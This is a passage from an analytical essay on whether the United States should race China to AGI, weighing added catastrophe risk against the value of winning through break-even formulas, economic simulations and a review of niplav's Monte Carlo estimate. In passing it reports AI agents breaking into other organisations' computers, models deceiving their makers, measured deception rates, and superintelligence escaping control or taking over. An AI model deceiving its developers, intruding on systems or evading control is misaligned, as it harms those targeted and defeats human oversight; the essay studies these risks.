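Most of this pressure comes from other American companies. Even if the United States stopped trying to beat China, Anthropic and OpenAI would still compete for customers, investors and staff, and have reasons to cut corners. The risk due to the national race is therefore smaller than the risk due to competition in general. However, the government could limit domestic competition by imposing the same rules on every company, and American officials often cite China as their reason not to. So d should include the part of the domestic risk that such rules would have removed.

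### The case that racing adds little

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in November 2025 the cost of the safety rules under discussion in the United States. The main bills would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results to the government. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that OpenAI might need $25 million to do the same work. Training OpenAI's next major model would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about 0.1% to that cost.

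People at AI laboratories told him that the real costs were mostly complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent of training costs. He guessed that the next demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent. If America could train a model 10 times as large as China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards.

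If this is right, a country can race almost as fast with these precautions as without them. A sensible racer would keep them, so d would be smaller than in a model where every safety measure slows the racer down. Some of the precautions might even help in the race, because secure data centres keep out Chinese spies as well as containing hostile AIs.

But this estimate covers only the cost of looking for danger. If a $25 million test revealed that a model was deceiving its makers, the company might have to delay a product worth billions or restart the training. The rules Alexander priced mostly require companies to report such a result, and leave them free to carry on. The low cost of the rules is good evidence that a country would gain very little by dropping them, but much weaker evidence about the risk of carrying on after a test goes badly.

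Another reason to expect a small d is that extra effort may make very little difference to whether alignment succeeds. If advanced AI is easy to align, or works out the right values for itself, as some philosophers have suggested, even a hurried project would be safe. A careful project would fail too if nobody can control something far more intelligent than people. Racing adds risk only if alignment is hard enough that a hurried project would fail but a project with more time would succeed.

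Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is easy, a 20 per cent chance that it is hopeless, and a 30 per cent chance that effort matters. Suppose also that when effort matters, a careful project fails 20 per cent of the time and a racing one 70 per cent. The total risk is then 26 per cent for the careful project and 41 per cent for the racing one, so d is 15 points. That is just below the break-even risk of about 16 points that the worked example gives for v = 0.5 when m is changed to 26 per cent. If the chance that effort matters were only 10 per cent, d would be 5 points and racing would be much easier to defend.

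However, the hopeless case makes d small only if both projects build superintelligence. A careful project might discover that it could not control what it was about to build, and stop. If a rival would also stop after seeing the same evidence, holding back could prevent a catastrophe even though alignment was impossible.

Amodei's essay is useful evidence that effort matters now, because he has changed his mind about whether slowing down would help. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to act in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He describes current models as an almost endless gold mine of insight, and believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His own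 company would have to slow down, though he wants competitors to slow down with it. If he is right, a year of delay reduces the risk more late in the race than early in it, because researchers can learn more from the later models. A country with a lead would then gain the most safety by keeping it until the models were dangerous enough to study, and using it for alignment work at that point.

### Do leaders spend their leads on safety?

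Aschenbrenner hopes that America would spend part of a long lead on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this hope, because when all teams' capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to zero.

But the leaders in that model know how much danger they are in, so they always spend as much of their lead on safety as they can. Real leaders may not do this. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal, while the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to give up any of the country's lead to reduce it.

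Leading laboratories have a mixed record, at best, of slowing down. In March 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead, a public letter asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than its GPT-4 for six months. None did. Amodei's later view that a pause would have achieved little at the time is a reasonable defence, but it means the episode cannot show that leaders will stop when it matters. The slower reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and the delay to Mythos are better examples of leaders giving up some speed, although the two companies slowed their reinforcement learning after their systems had already misbehaved in the real world.

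Amodei's plan for slowing the frontier shows how reluctant even a worried leader is to slow down alone. Anthropic committed itself to the first of the plan's three steps, which is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second step limits the pace of progress and requires other companies in democratic countries to join in. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time for safety without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

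An American company that slows down out of caution risks losing ground to its domestic rivals, even if the country stays ahead of China. In late 2025 Alexander estimated that America's advantage in computing power amounted to a lead of one to two years. If Anthropic had stopped for six months, America would still have been ahead of China, but Anthropic might have fallen behind OpenAI and Google. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Only the government could use the national lead for caution, by making every American company slow down together, and Johnson and Trump have rejected that. For now, a larger lead would let America slow down for longer without falling behind China, but it wouldn't make a slowdown much more likely.

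### Would a Chinese lead be more dangerous?

The risk may depend on who is ahead as well as on how fast they move. People who favor an American lead usually start by pointing out that most research on misaligned AI has come from Western countries, and that fewer people in China seem to have thought deeply about how a superintelligence could escape control. This gap may reflect the West's lead in AI research generally, so it could change if China moved ahead. A Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, because China would have to overtake a strong American industry that was still trying to win.

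The Chinese government might have combined the country's AI projects by then, which would partly make up for this. With no domestic competitors, a single national project could do more safety work than several companies racing each other.

The opposite argument is that the Chinese Communist Party could be unusually quick to slow AI development because it cares about little except staying in power, the same trait that makes its victory unattractive. A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the party as well as humanity, and the party is used to watching for threats. It already supervises Chinese AI companies closely and could place officials inside them to look for signs of disobedience. American governments are more reluctant to interfere in private companies and might act only after a public outcry. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that a Politburo member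 he met in China took the possibility of an AI takeover very seriously.

China has sometimes put other aims ahead of speed. It has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States had agreed to sell it, to build up its own chip industry. This suggests that its leaders will not do everything possible to reach AGI first, but it is weak evidence that they are cautious about misalignment. They may just expect a long contest and want their own chips to win it.

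A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI also has to find out about it in time. The Soviet leadership had strong reasons to prevent a disaster at Chernobyl, but officials who reported problems risked being blamed for them. A Chinese engineer who found that a model was deceiving its makers would have to tell superiors who were under pressure to beat America. If they ignored the warning, the engineer could not safely go to the newspapers. An American engineer could, as Benton and Coxon have shown by resigning and explaining why. The Chinese Communist Party might therefore be more willing than Washington to slow down but take longer to learn of the danger.

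Censorship might also train Chinese models to deceive, though the evidence so far does not support this. The models learn to avoid or distort subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, which might make them better at hiding other things. In one comparison of downloadable models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5 per cent, while two American models had rates of about 47 and 59 per cent. The two American models were not their country's best, so the comparison is a poor guide to the most advanced models.

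Neither argument is strong enough to show even which country's AGI would be more likely to escape control. If the difference were 10 percentage points, raising America's chance of building AGI first from 50 to 90 per cent would add 4 points to d if the American AGI were riskier, or subtract 4 if the Chinese AGI were. Either effect is much smaller than the 15 points that haste added in the example about alignment's difficulty, so anyone who accepts that figure should worry more about how fast the leader is moving than about which country is leading.

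## How much does racing change who wins?

In the worked example, racing raised a country's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, which is a high estimate of its effect. The difference, p − q, counts only the futures in which racing turns a defeat into a victory, so it is small for a country that would probably win anyway. To win, a country must also stay ahead after building AGI first, and be able to turn its lead into dominance.

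### Where the two countries stand

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then.

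Other measures show a larger gap. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model, China's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts overall. The gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. A lead of three to nine months is a fair estimate from this evidence.

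America's lead in computing power is much bigger. Of the world's AI computing power since 2022, 72 per cent has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images of cooling equipment that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American one. They expect the Chinese centre to stay far behind until at least 2028.

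Chips limit China more than buildings or electricity do. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a little more than twice as much. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

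The value of racing therefore depends on when AGI arrives. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still behind. If that is right, America could slow down for a year without losing its advantage in chips. A slowdown lasting well into the 2030s would be much riskier, because by then China might be making advanced chips in quantity and have plenty of electricity to run them.

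### Would a small lead grow?

The best reason to expect a large p − q is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and the leader builds a system that doubles the speed of its research. Six months later the follower has a similar system, but the leader has done a year's work in that time and is now twice as far ahead. It also has a better system to use for further research. If the two sides were almost level when this began, a lead of a few weeks could decide who wins.

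*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, simulates a leading and a following economy to see when a head start lasts. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. These gaps can widen because better AI is used more widely, wider use provides data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But imitation and the spread of ideas tend to close them.

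When hardware is plentiful and technology tends to spread, a lead grows if:

βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. The two λs are the rates at which the technology gap and the gap in use would otherwise close. If both close at 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, and the lead grows when β and ρ are each a little above 0.2. In most runs a shortage of hardware interrupts this loop, but a lead can still grow if the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware.

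Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, varying the strength of each feedback, the size and length of the head start, the shortage of hardware, and how productive an AGI is compared with a person. Investment adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The table gives the share of runs in which the two economies converged and the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

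| Head start | Converged, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the leader kept pulling away, but slowly, and was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

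These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each value evenly from a wide range, and for several values, including β and ρ, there is no evidence about where in the range the truth lies. The most important range is for how the technology gap changes by itself, from closing at up to 30 per cent a year to widening at up to 50 per cent. Sytsma treats any widening as an intelligence explosion. Widening makes up five-eighths of the range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Of those, 1,942 (about 78 per cent) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 per cent) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development should therefore expect few leads to become overwhelming.

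A longer head start helps only modestly. Extending it from three months to six raises the share of hundredfold gaps by 6 or 7 percentage points, and extending it from six months to twelve adds at most 4 more. But which country leads is fixed in the model. If the two countries were so close that racing decided which one started the intelligence explosion, racing would matter far more than these differences suggest.

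The model also assumes that nobody loses control of AI. This is a serious omission here because an intelligence explosion increases both p − q and d, the added risk of catastrophe. Racing has the most effect on who wins in the same futures in which AI improves too fast for its makers to check it. It would therefore be a mistake to combine a high p − q from a fast scenario with a low d from a slow one.

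### Could America win without racing?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is in computing power, which he puts at nine to one, rather than a few months' lead in research. By pacing, he means running research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power laboratories use for it, while people keep using AI as before. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good.

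On that estimate, an American laboratory that halved its speed would still move at 95 per cent of the Chinese pace and would lose less than a month of its lead in a year. Parrack also doubts that sprinting is always faster. After its agents broke into other organisations' computers, OpenAI had lost weeks to months by October 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

This estimate has a problem, though. A laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival for a year would add about eleven months to its lead, but the actual gap has hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is about three. The more likely explanation is that followers have an easier job, because they know what is possible and can copy much of how to do it. Another possibility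 is that the speed advantage is recent, since it depends on AI that is good at research.

Copying can be quick. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Chinese model anyone could download had strong abilities of the same kind.

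Some of this copying depends on access to American technology. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November 2026 the US government and the American laboratories moved to block all three, but it is too early to know how well this will work. The columnist She Zongming argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro shows Chinese progress does not depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences. That is some evidence, but Moonshot could have used outputs it collected earlier, and it released the model before the November measures.

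If followers copy the leader, racing gives the leader less of an advantage than it seems to. Each American advance also shortens China's path, and slower American progress leaves China less to copy until it catches up. Theft would reduce the advantage further. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the methods behind them, and he thinks laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. A country that sprinted to AGI with poor security might end up supplying it to its rival too.

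Better security and tighter limits on chip sales would therefore strongly affect who wins, and neither requires a laboratory to be less careful. Anthropic, which wants America well ahead, says the task is largely to avoid wasting the country's existing advantage in computing power. Security and chip limits also help a country that is holding back, so they raise q as well as p, and advocates of racing can't count them as a benefit of speed.

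Suppose America would win 80 per cent of the time if it slowed down for a year and 90 per cent of the time if it raced. If v, the value of a rival victory, is 0.5 and the other numbers are the same as in the worked example, the break-even risk falls from 19 points to about 5.

### Is China racing to AGI?

The Chinese state does not seem to be racing to AGI, though officials in Washington often treat Chinese companies' efforts to keep up with American ones as proof that it is. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is following a strategy that observers call "fast follow". It expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, accepts that its models may be a year or two behind in the meantime, and aims to lead in applying AI instead. JPMorganChase similarly finds that China is betting on rapid adoption at home, cheap models that are good enough, and technology exports, while the United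 States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage.

Chinese companies' 2026 releases fit this description fairly well. She notes that between late July and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Chinese developers released only fast, cheap versions of their models and no flagships, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another.

China may also be behaving this way out of necessity. With a tenth of the world's AI computing power, it cannot win a sprint, so it makes sense for it to compete in some other way even if its leaders would rather race. They might change course once they had enough chips, or if they became convinced that AGI was close. A secret programme is also possible, though one the size of America's would be difficult to hide because analysts can count cooling towers in satellite images. The evidence suggests that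 China is following closely and is not yet making an all-out attempt to be first.

This affects p − q in two ways. First, if China is not sprinting, America would probably reach AGI first even at a slower pace, so q is already high. Second, an American sprint could prompt China to start one. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that China would have a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". A highly publicised American programme, with a president saying that whoever wins AI wins, seems very likely to have that effect.

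### What does the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern grants that America would very likely beat China to AGI, because only America is racing. But he expects the victory to shock China's leaders into starting an emergency programme. They would know that AGI was possible and roughly how to build it, and might need a year or two at most to catch up. Gwern asks advocates of racing to say exactly what America would do in that time.

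He considers some possible answers. America could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking them. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could buy China off with a share of the technology, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China caught up. He rejects "ask the AGI" as an answer because a clever adviser can't help if the government refuses to carry out the only plans that would work.

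Gwern compares the race to AGI with the development of the atomic bomb. The United States built the bomb first because it feared Germany would, and its success made other countries want one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing the Soviet Union before it could catch up. An attack might have preserved the American monopoly, but no American government was going to launch one. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

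The best reply is that the leader can stay ahead for good without attacking anybody, by using its computing power and letting its AI keep improving itself. Sytsma's model gives this reply some support, but where an intelligence explosion produced a hundredfold gap in income, the gap took about ten years on average to open. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, which gives China a strong reason to respond in the first year. A much faster explosion would avoid this difficulty, but it would also leave the least time to check whether the AI was safe.

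Aschenbrenner also suggests using a lead to pause and work on safety. That is a good reason to want a lead, but it doesn't address Gwern's point, because when the pause ended, the rival would be closer and the leader would face the same choice. If the rival can catch up within a year or two, finishing first should not count as a victory in p.

### Could AGI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Even a large and lasting lead might not let one nuclear power dominate another. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues, according to the editors' summary, that AGI would provide neither a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike nor a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test a plan on the real target beforehand. The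 defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade.

The attacker also needs a nearly perfect strike. Destroying 99 per cent of an arsenal of 500 warheads would leave five, enough to destroy five cities. A government would have to risk millions of its own citizens' lives on an untested plan, probably one its AI had drawn up.

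Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find and disable such weapons. Fearon's list of countermeasures is most convincing when the two sides have similar technology. A leader with a hundred times its rival's income could buy far more sensors and interceptors than the rival could buy decoys. But that gap would open only after a long divergence, and the rival would have years to anticipate it. Aschenbrenner also writes that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". This comparison partly weakens his argument, because the United States was unable to dominate the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly.

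A stronger argument is that a dominant country might never need to attack its rival's nuclear weapons. Amodei's worry about a takeover by surveillance and propaganda is one example. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over a bribed official, a hacked company or a growing dependence on foreign AI. Enough of these small losses could end a country's independence, even if no single one was worth a war. However, the target could resist by guarding its networks and using its own AI, which on present evidence would be months rather than decades behind.

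Mistaken beliefs about AGI could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, warns that a state might attack because it fears its rival will soon be able to disarm it. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, unclear period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer.

If deterrence holds, it protects whichever country loses the race. A China with the leading AGI could not safely invade the United States or impose a government on it. It could still set the terms of trade, sell surveillance systems to more dictators, and put heavy pressure on neighbours that have no nuclear weapons. Those would be serious losses, especially for Taiwan, but they would be a shift in power rather than a rival victory in the sense used so far.

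The formula can allow for this by averaging the two cases. Suppose a world China dominates is worth 0.3, a world it leads but cannot dominate is worth 0.9, and coming first brings dominance 20 per cent of the time. China coming first is then worth 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. The table shows the break-even risk with and without this correction, assuming that America coming first is worth 1 and the baseline risk is 10 per cent.

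| Effect of racing on America's chance of coming first | China's first place always brings dominance (v = 0.3) | It brings dominance 20% of the time (v = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 90% | 27 points | 8 points |
| From 80% to 90% | 7 points | 2 points |

Someone who would accept 27 points of extra risk therefore has to believe both that America would lose half the time if it didn't race and that China could then overcome or get around American nuclear weapons. Doubting either belief cuts the acceptable extra risk to less than a third of that, and doubting both cuts it to about 2 points.

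## What does an explicit calculation of both sides show?

The break-even figures so far rest on illustrative numbers. In July 2024 the forum writer niplav tried to estimate the real ones in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*. niplav was frustrated with debates in which one person says AI might kill everyone, another replies that otherwise China would build it first, and neither gives a probability. niplav expected the calculation to favour not racing, but it favoured racing.

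### How niplav's estimate works

niplav used a Monte Carlo calculation, a method for dealing with quantities that nobody knows exactly. For each quantity, niplav chose a range of values and decided which parts of the range were more likely. A computer then picked a random value from every range, worked out how good the result would be, and repeated this 100,000 times. The average of all the results is the expected value.

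The program compares two policies. In one, the United States and China race to develop "transformative AI", a term that covers much the same systems as AGI. In the other, the United States drops out and China develops it alone. Extinction is worth 0, and a future shaped by an international project that develops AGI without time pressure is worth 1. The table shows niplav's average inputs and the results of multiplying them.

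| Who develops AGI | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, alone | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International project | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

niplav gives China the higher risk because alignment seems to have received less attention there. The figure is no higher than 20 per cent partly because niplav thinks success depends mostly on whether alignment turns out to be easy, and only a little on effort. China's government might also act more coherently once it was convinced. If Xi Jinping decided that AGI threatened human survival, niplav expects that view to spread through the Chinese state, whereas the same warning from an American president would immediately become a partisan issue.

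The value of 0.80 for a Chinese victory is more contentious. niplav expects most of the value of the future to come from settling the universe after long reflection, and expects almost every government to be bad at that. niplav also sees a 35 per cent chance that the Americans in charge of AGI would ignore the public and keep power for themselves. niplav would not give up 10 per cent of a lifespan to avoid living as people do in China, but calls the persecution of the Uyghurs a glaring exception to this mild view and doesn't try to quantify it.

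For each race, the program draws a date for each country, and the country with the earlier date wins. The median American date is about 2037, and the Chinese dates come from the same ranges, shifted one year later.

Racing scored 0.754 on average and ceding the race scored 0.722. With so many draws, sampling error could shift these averages by only one or two thousandths, so the gap comes from the inputs rather than chance. More draws would not show whether the inputs are right.

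The results for ceding also varied more, with a variance of 0.161 against 0.123 for racing, which might give a cautious person a further reason to race. But the program understates the spread of outcomes for both policies, because it treats a 15 per cent risk of extinction as a 15 per cent discount on the value of every future. Treating extinction as an event that either happens or doesn't leaves the averages unchanged but raises the variances to about 0.26 for ceding and 0.23 for racing.

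niplav then added a third policy, in which the United States tries to persuade China to join an international project and cedes the race if it fails. With a 10 per cent chance of success this scored 0.748, slightly worse than racing. With a 20 per cent chance it scored 0.774, which is better. niplav's summary accordingly gives 20 per cent as the chance at which advocacy becomes worthwhile, but that was just the next value tested. The averages imply that the two policies are equal at about 13 per cent.

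### Checking the result by hand

The figures from here on are unpublished recalculations from niplav's averages. A race is worth 0.855 if the United States wins and 0.64 if China does, so the United States must win about 53 per cent of the time for the average to be 0.754. The date ranges give the same answer. Racing is worth more than ceding as long as the United States wins more than about 38 per cent of races.

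With these inputs, niplav's estimate implies that racing adds no risk of catastrophe. If the United States wins 53 per cent of races with a 10 per cent risk, and China wins the rest with a 20 per cent risk, the overall risk from racing is 14.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent from ceding. Haste makes each country more dangerous, but racing also gives the safer country a chance to win, and the two effects roughly cancel out. People who want to race usually argue that beating China is worth some extra danger, but this calculation cannot support that argument, because in it racing adds no danger.

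A small change to the risks therefore reverses the result. Racing and ceding are equal if the American risk in a race is about 16 per cent instead of 10. Racing also loses its advantage if haste raises each country's risk by 4 percentage points more than niplav assumed, or if China's risk when developing AGI alone and unhurried is below about 11 per cent instead of 15.

niplav's own risk estimates were much higher than the ones in the program. A footnote to the post put the chance of catastrophe at about 55 per cent. In a later reply to a reader, niplav gave about 60 per cent with a race and about 45 per cent without one, and explained that the post had used lower figures to take the perspective of a typical reader. If those risks apply whichever country wins, racing scores about 0.35 and ceding about 0.47. So by niplav's own estimates, the title of the post is wrong.

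That result, however, depends on niplav's mild view of Chinese rule. On the scale used earlier, where an American victory is worth 1, a Chinese victory is worth 0.84 (0.80 / 0.95), which is higher than most of the values that seemed believable. The table shows how the result changes with this and other inputs.

| Change to niplav's averages | Racing | Not racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.72 |
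| Risk is 60% with a race and 45% without | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| A future led by China is worth 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Both of these changes | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The United States wins 84% of races | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| The United States wins 90% of the time if it races, 80% if it slows down | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Someone who thinks a Chinese-led future is worth only 0.5 should race even with niplav's later risks, though by a narrow margin. With niplav's original risks, that person would accept an American racing risk of up to 53 per cent before preferring to cede. The threshold is so high because the model assumes that not racing means certain defeat. The last row drops that assumption and supposes that slowing down cuts the American risk from 10 to 5 per cent, the same reduction niplav gives China. Holding back is then the better policy. If slowing down did not reduce the American risk, the two policies would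 be almost equal.

niplav's inputs do agree with one independent judgement. In niplav's estimate, the gap between the two victories is 0.215, of which about 41 per cent comes from the higher risk and 59 per cent from the lower value. This is almost exactly the split of two fifths to three fifths that a commenter guessed in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*. Two guesses that agree are still guesses, but the match suggests that niplav's view of China was not eccentric among people who think about these questions.

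### What readers objected to

One reader pointed out that the program draws the American and Chinese dates independently. Most of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is about how hard it is to build, which is the same for both countries. If AGI needs ten times more computing power than expected, it will arrive late everywhere. But the program might draw 2033 for China and 2058 for the United States, as if AGI were easy to build in one country and hard in the other. This is why a one-year lead is worth so little in the model. The reader suggested drawing one date and putting China a year behind, give or take a year.

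niplav agreed, changed the program so that China's date depended on the American one, and reported that the results barely moved. That is surprising. Taken exactly as the reader described it, the suggestion would have the United States winning about 84 per cent of races, which raises the value of racing to 0.82. niplav presumably allowed China's lag to vary much more. The correction makes racing look better, but only while ceding remains the alternative. A country that would win 84 per cent of races has a comfortable lead, and it would probably still win quite often if it slowed down a little.

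Several readers thought that comparing racing with ceding was the main mistake. One doubted that many supporters of a pause want the United States to stop while China continues. Those supporters might want a pause that gives governments time to write rules, or one that ends if China refuses to join. niplav answered that some people do favour stopping unilaterally, and that with slightly different numbers they might be right.

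The objection that most weakens niplav's conclusion came from another reader, who had built a similar model and argued that China would not be certain to win if the United States slowed down, and might slow down as well. niplav conceded the point but didn't know how to model it. The reader suggested giving the United States one chance of winning if it races and another if it does not, as the break-even formula does. With niplav's other inputs, slowing down would be as good as racing if the United States had only about an 18 per cent chance of winning without a race, or 24 per cent if slowing down did not make American AGI any safer. America's chance of winning after a modest slowdown is probably well above both figures, because it has far more computing power than China.

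The same reader built a model that favoured not racing, and had to "contort the parameter values" to reverse that result. The reader warned that the model was a rough draft and might contain unfair assumptions. Two people using similar methods reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they described the alternatives and the risks differently.

The calculation also leaves out speeds between an all-out race and withdrawal. One reader argued that a country with a lead should use it to reduce the risk rather than just try to finish as early as possible. niplav accepted this, and thought that a wider American lead and an earlier arrival of AGI could reverse the result. On the calculation's averages, if the United States races, cutting its risk by one percentage point is worth giving up about 2.3 points of its chance of winning. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the safety rules under discussion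 in late 2025 would add only about 1 per cent to training costs, so a race under those rules would be better than an unrestricted one if the rules reduced the danger even slightly.

The objection niplav regretted most concerned the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Even if both governments would prefer slower progress, each may still race for fear of the other, and a program that treats China's behaviour as fixed cannot represent a deal between them. niplav wrote of leaving this out only for lack of a way to quantify it. Readers disagreed about how much including it would change the result. One argued that ordinary expected-value reasoning reliably gives the wrong answer when two players reason alike. Another replied that the American and Chinese governments are nothing like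 copies of each other, and that they can respond to each other's moves over time, which makes cooperation possible without any unusual theory of choice.

A supporter of an international project made the simpler objection that the United States can propose one and keep racing until China agrees. niplav had assumed that a country whose proposal failed would then cede the race. If it could go back to racing with nothing lost, any chance of agreement above zero would justify the proposal. If the attempt lowered America's chance of winning from 53 to 45 per cent, a 7 per cent chance of agreement would be enough.

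However, niplav's project may be better than what governments could agree on. It takes about 20 years longer than an American racer and has only a 2 per cent risk. Rodriguez and Cox describe a looser arrangement called Plan A, in which each country regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing. Suppose such a deal had a 5 per cent risk and produced a future worth 0.9. If failing to reach it still meant ceding the race, the attempt would need about a 24 per cent chance of success, nearly twice what niplav's project needs.

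Some readers rejected the whole exercise. One thought that so many arbitrary inputs showed that using numbers was futile, and that people might as well rank the possible futures. niplav answered that choosing a policy also requires knowing how likely each future is. niplav is right, because a person who ranks an American victory above a Chinese one, and both above extinction, could consistently favour either policy.

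The same reader caricatured the most pessimistic view. In it, shutting down AI development is worth more than 0.2, an international project is worth between 0 and 0.2, and a future in which either country develops AGI is worth no more than extinction. Another reader said this was essentially their real position. On this view, racing and ceding both score zero, so it makes no difference who wins.

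### Other attempts to put numbers on both sides

Few people have tried to calculate both dangers, as niplav did, and most who weigh them do so in words. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest because its costs are higher and its benefits lower than supporters think, but they do not estimate by how much. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for RAND, models the contest between the United States and China mathematically but still describes the risks of AGI as "not-yet-quantified".

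Rendall and colleagues also weigh the dangers in words, but they include one that niplav leaves out, the risk that a race could start a war. They worry, for example, that each side might believe it would win because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles. If a major war is worth 0.4 in niplav's model, as in the earlier illustration, racing stops being better than ceding if it adds only about 9 percentage points to the chance of one.

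Other estimates cover only the risk of catastrophe. In the discussion of why a Chinese victory would be worse, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks there might still be a 50 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI if a developer devoted about 5 per cent more of its resources to safety than short-term commercial interest would justify. That is five times niplav's figure for an American racer, and it assumes some extra care. But it does not include how much the risk would fall if the developer had more time, so it cannot show whether holding back is worthwhile.

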